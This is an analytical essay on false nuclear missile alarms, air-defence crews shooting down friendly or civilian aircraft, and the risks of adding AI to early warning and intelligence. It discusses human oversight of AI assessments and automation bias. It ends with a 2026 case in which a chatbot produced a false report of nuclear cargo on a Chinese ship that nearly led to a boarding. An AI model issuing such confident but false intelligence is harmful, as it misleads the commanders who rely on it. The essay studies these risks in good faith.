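
The fault was in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed blank, so NORAD couldn't see what it was sending the other posts. This explanation may be incomplete, since Podvig points out that random twos do not account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared at one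 post for a few seconds on 28 May.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. But it took 33 minutes to end the alert. They report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident", to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, however, such a conference also sets off preparations for war, which is why Pacific Command's aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater place the take-off after, not before, NORAD's assurance that there was no attack. Podvig sees no good reason for either conference.

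NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault. On 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles and the Pentagon's showed 6. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so crews started their engines again. They did so even though everyone now knew that the display could show a mass attack when there was none, and a second one should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether an attack was under way. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the missile display conference ended within minutes. SAC kept its alert going until 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that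 afternoon, records that the alarm stayed below that level.

Officers at the command posts could check the sensors, but officials above them might have only a telephone call to go on. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of night. Gates's story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Brzezinski believed in the attack after the officers with access to the sensors had begun to doubt it.

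The two official investigations differ in tone. GAO concluded that the false messages of 1979 and 1980 "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. Both statements can be true, because a war would have required many more bad decisions than a diplomatic crisis.

NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a screen showing what it sent out. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers, which in effect extended the cross-check to SAC's first precaution.

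### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet missile-warning bunker near Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. A computer classified the signals as launches, and the system automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. The most likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight reflected from high clouds.

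Petrov had no confirmation from the bunker's optical images or from radar, but radar could not yet have detected missiles so far away. He also knew from his training that an American attack should involve hundreds of missiles. By most accounts, he decided within about five minutes and told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he was not certain.

Tension was high. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike that year.

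There is little reason to doubt Petrov's account of what he did, but good reason to doubt the claim, made by Physics Today and many others, that he prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles. At least three levels of command stood between him and a decision to launch, and officers at any of them might have recognised the error. Soviet forces also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so an alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

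### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts of what followed. According to Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, computers classified the rocket as a combat missile. Its path resembled that of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Russian officers had considered the possibility of a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch to more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar operators.

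The operators tracked the rocket and saw within minutes that it was flying away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen. Relations with the United States were fairly calm, although Russia was at war in Chechnya.

The accounts differ most on who made the decision. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket with his generals. Sokov also thought the alert had reached the briefcase. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably went no higher than the command centre of the early-warning forces, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. Russian journalists suggested reasons to exaggerate, such as reminding the West of Russia's power and protecting the early-warning forces from a reorganisation. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, who had stepped down as CIA director two weeks before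 the launch, later testified that there was "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

This dispute affects Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the chance that leaders would launch on a false warning in a calm period. The rocket incident was their only case, and if Podvig is right, no leader had to decide whether to launch during it, so no case supports the estimate.

### Why the officers doubted the alarms

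The readiness of SAC's crews to start their engines on weak evidence fits the theory of thresholds, because an engine start does little harm and is easy to reverse, whereas a bomber caught on the ground is lost. Brown told Carter that SAC took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. These preparations are riskier if the other side can see them. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official could not promise that they would not.

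Officers deciding whether an attack had really begun relied partly on the expectation that an attack was unlikely. That expectation is a good reason to demand more evidence in peacetime, when the base rate of attacks is low, but a much weaker one in a crisis. An officer who expects an attack could explain a blank radar screen as sabotage or jamming. Podvig argues that if planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will shape both the checklists and the judgement of the people using them.

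The other expectation concerned what an attack would look like. Petrov is the best evidence that this expectation can hold up under tension. He doubted the alarm in one of the worst years of the Cold War because he thought nobody would begin an attack with five missiles. But his reasoning works only if the attacker does what the defender expects. The same reasoning should have made the single rocket of 1995 easy to dismiss, yet it matched a plan that Russian officers had studied. The simulated attack of November 1979 was designed to look real, so expectations about the form of an attack did not help, and the officers had to rely on the sensors.

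People who are ready to dismiss alarms may dismiss a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had already complained of complacency after the November alarm. The cry-wolf studies are somewhat reassuring because people who can check an alarm quickly tend to keep responding to it. Officers with direct access to the sensors could make that check, but officials who relied on a telephone call could not.

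### Only the alarms that ended well

If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, the records of it would probably have been lost and few people would be left to study it. The surviving record would therefore look equally reassuring whether the chance of disaster in each serious alarm had been one in a million or one in a hundred. Even taken at face value, a record of 147 serious alarms without a disaster is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster of up to 2% per alarm. At the 1979 rate of 78 alarms a year, a 2% chance would mean more than one disaster a year on average. A longer record would narrow the range, but most of its alarms would be ones that officers dismissed easily in calm periods, so it would still provide little evidence about the risk during a crisis.

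According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the outcomes of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms depended partly on timing. If one had occurred during Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation, officials might have launched bombers or done something worse. The submarine missile launches of March 1980 came only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If the two events had coincided, the satellites would have shown real launches while the displays showed a mass attack.

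Selection also makes the public record overstate how close some alarms came to war and how reliable the checks were. Cases become famous when someone tells them dramatically, and both Petrov's decision and Yeltsin's briefcase have been exaggerated in retelling. Official accounts may instead lean towards reassurance. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) advised Carter to tell the public that human safeguards would "catch all false alerts", less than a year after a simulated attack had put fighters in the air.

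### What AI could change

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, covers both the case for using AI in early warning and the risks. American systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically. AI could process satellite, radar and intelligence data faster, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and recognise a faulty sensor from unusual readings. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks.

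The historical incidents offer a rough test of these ideas. Software that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data would have caught the false missiles of June 1980, but NORAD later achieved much the same with ordinary error checks. The simulated attack of 1979 might well have matched known missiles, and only a comparison with the live sensors would have exposed it. A classifier trained on enough sunlit clouds might have prevented Petrov's alarm if its training data included the unusual angle of the sun that night. In 1995, the rocket did fly like a Trident, but the crew lacked Norway's notice of the launch. An AI system that searched diplomatic messages for an innocent explanation could have found that notice, and this may be the most promising use of AI in the four cases.

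Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to wait for radar confirmation or call the other side. But commanders could instead demand an earlier decision, especially if they believed that the enemy's AI was just as fast. Whether AI gives leaders more time therefore depends on the procedures for using it as well as on its speed.

The main objection to adding AI is that a human check stops working when the human defers to the machine. Podvig notes that in June 1980 officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers, even though the satellites and radars showed no attack. He asks what would have happened if the display had been a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the AI had produced the assessment.

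This comparison is somewhat unfair to the officers, who doubted the numbers within minutes and were slow mainly to end the alert. But the two kinds of error do differ. In 1980, the officers had three clues: the numbers made no sense, they differed from post to post, and the sensors contradicted them. A mistaken AI assessment could be coherent and identical at every post. Officers would then have only the third clue, and they would notice it only if they still checked the sensor data separately.

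AI that combines data from the sensors could also undermine the two-sensor rule. If one program turns the satellite and radar data into a single label, an error in that program affects both sources, even though the sensors rely on different physics. The satellite and radar may then seem to agree only because the same software interpreted both. An AI that comments on the two sources but leaves each one visible would avoid much of this problem. The choice between these designs is a practical one, because the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines such data and finds connections human analysts might miss, according to Agahi.

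AI could reduce the number of false alarms without reducing the danger. Suppose it cut serious alarms from 78 a year to 8. The risk would still rise if officers became more than about ten times as likely to act wrongly on each one. Some increase would be natural, because people rightly trust an alarm more when false ones are rare, and the false alarms that got past the AI would be the ones that looked most like an attack. Officers would also have less practice, with a serious alarm every six or seven weeks instead of every five days. AI would reduce the risk only if false alarms fell by a larger factor than officers' readiness to act on them grew, and nobody has measured that change in readiness in a warning centre.

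A new classifier is also difficult to test because developers can count the harmless events it rejects but not the real attacks it would miss. A filter that removes false alarms might therefore also remove part of a real attack, and nobody would know beforehand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that governments may no longer be able to assume that they can test such technology adequately. It calls for comprehensive, independent and regular reviews of nuclear systems that take account of AI.

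### What governments have promised

Podvig quotes Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, as saying that AI should neither make decisions about using nuclear weapons nor be "in the loop" for them. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, which a later government can drop more easily than a treaty.

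The statement by Biden and Xi covers the final decision but not the warning and advice that lead to it. A government could keep that promise while AI sorted the sensor data, discarded alarms it classified as false, wrote the assessment and ranked the president's options. The 2022 promise goes further because it includes the information behind a decision. But an officer who reads an AI's assessment and passes it on is arguably "involved", even if the officer cannot check it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly objects that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments or have too little time to do otherwise. Douer and Meyer's conclusion that an operator can have full authority but almost no influence supports this concern.

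Even before AI, humans in the loop could lack an independent way to check a warning system. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missile force. Humans remained in the loop, but with their leaders out of reach, they would have had little besides the system's own signals to judge whether the conditions had been met.

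To cover warning as well as launch, governments would have to decide whether officers see the satellite and radar data before the AI's assessment, whether an AI may suppress an alarm without telling anyone, and how long a leader must be able to wait for a second source.

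## Air-defence crews that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

The officers who doubted false nuclear alarms usually had several minutes and a second set of sensors to consult. Air-defence crews may have neither, and some have fired on airliners or on their own side's aircraft. Investigators then questioned the crews and sometimes recovered recordings, so these cases can be easier to reconstruct than alarms that ended without anyone firing. In most of them, the machine's output can be separated from the other evidence available and from how much evidence the crew required before firing.

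### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. About 290 people died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments on it.

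The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner accurately. Its data tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet at about 380 knots and replying to IFF in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. They later reported that it was at 7,800 feet and 445 knots, replying in Mode II, which only military aircraft use.

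Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his comments that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues write that it identified this one as civilian. The system supplied the height, speed, course and IFF code, and people had to work out what they meant. An operator had already marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast.

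The F-14 label began with an IFF reply that probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on a console as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The area that the ship challenged did not move with the selected track, and the supervisor left it there for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The reply's code matched intelligence about Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track on the large screen. The ship's central computer, which matches replies to tracks, never held a Mode II reply for the airliner.

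The belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. When it was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began calling out its range whenever the internal voice circuit was free, and reported that its altitude was falling. His own console should have shown it rising. Navy medical experts suggested that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered the simpler explanations that the coordinator had confused range with altitude on his display, or that others had mistaken the falling ranges he called out for altitudes.

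A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The airliner was first labelled track 4474 and then track 4131. About two minutes before the shot, an operator called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported nearly the same speed for the airliner, though this may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out a related fault, in which the data link between ships gives two aircraft the same number.

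### Rejected data or a confusing display?

Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. Their strongest evidence is the behaviour of the officer who advised the captain on air threats. The readout in front of him showed the aircraft climbing, but he passed on reports of a descent without checking it. He testified that the data meant nothing to him because he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Another officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped up and told the captain that it might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the report.

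Aversion in the West Point study meant rejecting correct advice that the person had just seen, but the adviser didn't look at the correct altitude and then reject it. The crew didn't generally distrust machines either, since a single stray IFF reply had convinced several of them that they faced an F-14.

The US Department of Defense's inquiry also gives good reason to blame the display. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude in real time. To check it, he would have had to look away from the battle and read a column of figures on another display, and he preferred to rely on operators he considered better trained to do so. The screen in front of his air-warfare adviser showed the 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor as a single line. The airliner was well inside the corridor but more than 3 miles from its centre, and the captain treated that distance as evidence against its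 being a civilian flight.

The display and the identification procedure almost completely explain why the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14. They explain less well why the crew thought it was descending, because the correct altitude was available and several people misreported it or failed to check it. Crowe recommended a simple challenge procedure in which a senior officer would confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude.

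Much of the other evidence that persuaded the captain would have looked about the same for an airliner. The aircraft was flying almost straight at the ship, but the Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the centre of the air corridor, so most airliners bound for Dubai would have flown almost straight at it too. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. American ships had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to airliners, so crews had little experience of how often airliners fail to reply. Each of these observations was weaker evidence of hostile intent than the crew supposed. Altitude was more informative, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful indications that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

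The reviewers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that one report was unlikely to have decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have had to assume the unidentified aircraft was hostile. If Crowe was right, the main cause was the threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile, not the misreading. A rule that treats an unidentified aircraft like a known fighter makes sense only if attacks are fairly common or failing to stop one is much worse than destroying an airliner.

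### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Unlike Aegis in 1988, the Patriot system wrongly labelled an aircraft as a threat. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore thought they were the target.

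The classifier's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent towards its base. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, and the board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery challenged the aircraft and received no answer, but this was not an independent check on the classification, which was already partly based on the missing reply.

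The battery had few other sources of information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. However, it thought the most likely fault in the Tornado's IFF was a power failure, which might have stopped Mode 1 replies as well.

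The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The American inquiry put more emphasis on the aircraft's role. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the inquiry concluded that the IFF failure led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

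On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. The public summary of the investigation did not explain the misidentification. If both batteries used the same classification rules, they may have made the same error for the same reason.

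A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited it to heavy missile attacks. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. They also report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a crew that almost always confirms the machine's label contributes almost nothing to the decision.

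Firing on the Tornado may not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition, because the crew had little contrary evidence available. The people who chose the criteria, wrote the training and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment also influenced the decision to fire.

The Board's figures show that real threats were rare. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, but these were two of the 11 targets that the Board describes it shooting at. The friend-or-foe system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that it had never been properly repaired. The Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions, with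 new software, displays and training to support them.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on high alert for American retaliation. Iran had not closed its airspace to civilian flights.

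Iran's aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had not properly realigned the launcher's radar after the unit moved. The 107-degree error made an airliner climbing away from the airport appear to approach from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the clearance his orders required. An Iranian commander had said earlier that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

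On this account, the radar detected a real aircraft but gave the wrong direction, and the operator classified it as hostile. Checking the same radar again would have repeated the error. The command centre could have compared the target with civilian traffic, so requesting the required clearance was also the operator's best independent check. But the account comes from Iran, the state responsible for the shooting. Canadian investigators, who had no access to the unit or its crew, found no evidence of a premeditated attack but criticised Iran for providing too little evidence to support its explanation.

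### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to land on the aircraft carrier the cruiser was protecting in the Red Sea. The cruiser had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another F/A-18 returning to the carrier. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation, which appeared in December 2025.

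The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Some of its information was out of date, and some replies did not match tracks from other sensors. The data link that shared aircraft positions had also broken down repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The crew on watch did not know the IFF was not working.

An operator who doesn't know the equipment is faulty can greatly overestimate the odds of a threat. Suppose an enemy missile never gives a friendly reply. If working equipment fails to show a friend's reply 1% of the time, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a threat by 100. If a fault raises the failure rate to 50%, a missing reply only doubles them. An operator with a d′ of 2 should lower the threshold by 2.3 in the first case but only 0.35 in the second. An operator unaware of the fault will lower it by 2.3 in both cases, and the resulting error is larger than the whole effect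 of an alarm from the good classifier in the earlier example. The available findings point to this missing friendly identification rather than a false threat label from software.

Other evidence was available but incomplete. The cruiser Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had technical problems. The carrier's crew knew that its jets were coming back, but the two ships gave the aircrews conflicting information. People on the Gettysburg ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a code word, "Bittersweet", that warns of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw what was about to happen too late for it to help.

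The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the whole group of ships but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with it, and had not helped plan that day's air strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser as contributing factors. Forceful backup means crew members speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. TWZ quotes the investigators' finding that the team could not help the captain recover after he lost track of the situation.

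The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". They judged it against all the information available to the captain, and held that he could have understood and reduced the ship's technical and training problems beforehand. Fogarty had applied a more lenient standard to the Vincennes, judging its captain "prudent" based on the information the captain used, some of which was false. Under the later standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes's displays would have counted against the decision to fire. Because the standards differed, the two verdicts alone can't show that one captain needed less evidence to fire than the other.

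The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials repeatedly described all four accidents they investigated from the carrier's deployment, including the Gettysburg shootdown, as preventable despite the danger. The IFF problem extended beyond the Gettysburg, and the Navy told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis.

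### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States lost three F-15s to friendly fire in the early weeks of its 2026 war with Iran, as Slayton reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites sources who described the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire. No published finding establishes what any machine showed or why the attackers fired.

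On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, just after Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles towards ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected safely. In its first public explanation, the American military command for the region attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The assessment is preliminary, and "incorrect targeting" could describe a pilot's mistake, a wrong track passed on by someone else, or a fault in a sensor or weapon.

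### The cases compared

| Case | What the machine reported | Other evidence | The threshold for firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Correct climb and civilian-compatible IFF code; a stray military reply on one console | Altitude on nearby readouts; flight schedule; an officer's suggestion that it was an airliner | Low: surface battle under way, attack warnings, unidentified contacts assumed hostile |
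| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | False label: anti-radiation missile | Very little at the battery; waiting would probably have changed the label | Low: crew thought they were the target and had learned to trust the system |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Aircraft taken for a missile by two batteries; cause not public | Not public | Unclear, but soldiers violated launch procedures |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Real aircraft shown in the wrong direction, on Iran's account | Command centre, which the operator could not reach | Low: high alert, and the operator fired without clearance |
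| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link; no false threat label established | Planned return of the jets; calls to cease fire | Low: cruise missile and drone attack under way |
| Three F-15s, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| F-16, December 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established, but drone and missile attacks had just taken place |

The Tornado shootdown is the only clear case of a crew acting on a false threat label from a classifier. In the Vincennes, Gettysburg and Flight 752 cases, people judged the aircraft hostile themselves, using data that were correct, missing or misaligned. A more accurate classifier might have prevented some of these shootings, but not if it depended on the same faulty IFF or misaligned radar.

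### Had recent attacks already lowered the threshold?

The Vincennes case provides the best evidence that a crew's threshold for firing had fallen before the machine produced the decisive output. After an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the USS Stark, in May 1987, commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. According to the US Department of Defense's inquiry, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas by July 1988, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The captain's air-warfare adviser admitted that both had influenced his judgement.

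The same expectation of attack may have been counted several times in the decision to fire. It shaped the rules of engagement, made it natural to interpret the stray reply as an F-14's, and was on the captain's own list of reasons for firing.

Another ship, the USS Sides, tracked the same airliner from about 18 miles away. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because of its course, its lack of electronic emissions, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. But the Sides was not fighting small boats, and the airliner was not heading towards it, so waiting was less risky for him than for the captain of the Vincennes. This suggests that the crews' situations mattered as well as the data, and the captain of the Sides might have made the same decision as the captain of the Vincennes in the same position.

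The timing in the other cases fits this explanation, but the evidence is weaker. The Gettysburg fired during a Houthi attack that came sooner than its crew expected, and the Iranian operator fired while waiting for American retaliation. A lower threshold for firing was partly justified in both cases because attacks had become more likely.

But fighting can also increase the number of aircraft that pose no threat to the crew. The Gettysburg's own group had sent jets to bomb Yemen that night, and they had to return. Even during the invasion of Iraq, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. The base rate of real threats can therefore stay low when attacks increase, particularly along a route where friendly aircraft are due to return.

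### The shots that crews did not take

Militaries rarely investigate correct decisions not to fire. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft, and the inquiry reports no shootings among those 125. Some of the ships' crews may have held fire despite evidence as alarming as the Vincennes crew had. The Vincennes's captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited more than a minute longer, partly because it was giving off no radar signals.

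Calculating how often crews correct a machine's errors requires a record of the times they refused to fire. If Patriot wrongly labelled two aircraft as missiles in 2003 and crews fired on both, they caught none of its errors. If it wrongly labelled 200 and crews fired on two, they caught 99%. The known shootdowns would be the same in either case. They also provide little evidence about how often crews fail to fire on real missiles. A crew that becomes slower to fire may save airliners but let a missile through.

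A navy could collect the missing comparison by examining ships' data tapes from days when nobody fired and counting how often crews received a false indication of a threat and how often they rejected it. The Vincennes's tapes, for example, recorded its radar tracks, IFF replies and many of the operators' console actions second by second.

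## AI-written intelligence and target lists, 2023 to 2026

Software can now write intelligence reports and suggest entries for target lists, so an officer reading them may not know that a machine produced the content, whereas an air-defence crew knows that a hostile label came from a machine. Engineers can work out a radar system's error rate by counting its false alarms, but a sentence in a report comes with no error rate, and often with no sign of what the program read before producing it. The format of a finished report can also mislead readers into thinking that a person checked the content. That was a reasonable assumption before AI, when somebody had to do some work to produce the report.

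### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and its author had used AI.

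The author was an analyst at US Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN story, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders believed the report and began preparing to board the ship. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

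All of this comes from anonymous sources. CNN cited four people familiar with the episode, and according to Schuler, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. Only one source said that it "almost started a war". A boarding would have been a serious incident, but a war would have required further decisions in both Washington and Beijing. Neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch, which had supplied the intelligence about the manifest, responded to CNN.

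Nobody has made public whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, what the analyst asked it, or why officials decided to look again. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its answer. But the chatbot could also have misread an ambiguous entry, such as a material with both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst would need different checks to catch each kind of mistake.

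The second use of AI added no evidence, because a program can format false claims as well as true ones, but it may have made the claim much more convincing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100 suspicious ships carries nuclear components, and that the chatbot reports them for 90% of those ships and 5% of the others. A report of nuclear components then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the chance that the ship carries them from 1% to 15%. If the report had also passed an analyst's check against independent evidence, which 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones pass, the chance would be 77%. A commander who wrongly assumed that the report had passed such a check would be about five times as confident as the evidence allowed.

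Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst. If the manifest contradicted the chatbot and the analyst didn't read it closely, this would be what Jovchevski and colleagues describe as the weak form of the bias, in which a person ignores contrary evidence that is easy to check. The description fits the commanders less well, because officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it. The commanders trusted a familiar kind of document, so a warning about trusting machines too much would not have helped them unless someone had also told them that a machine was involved.

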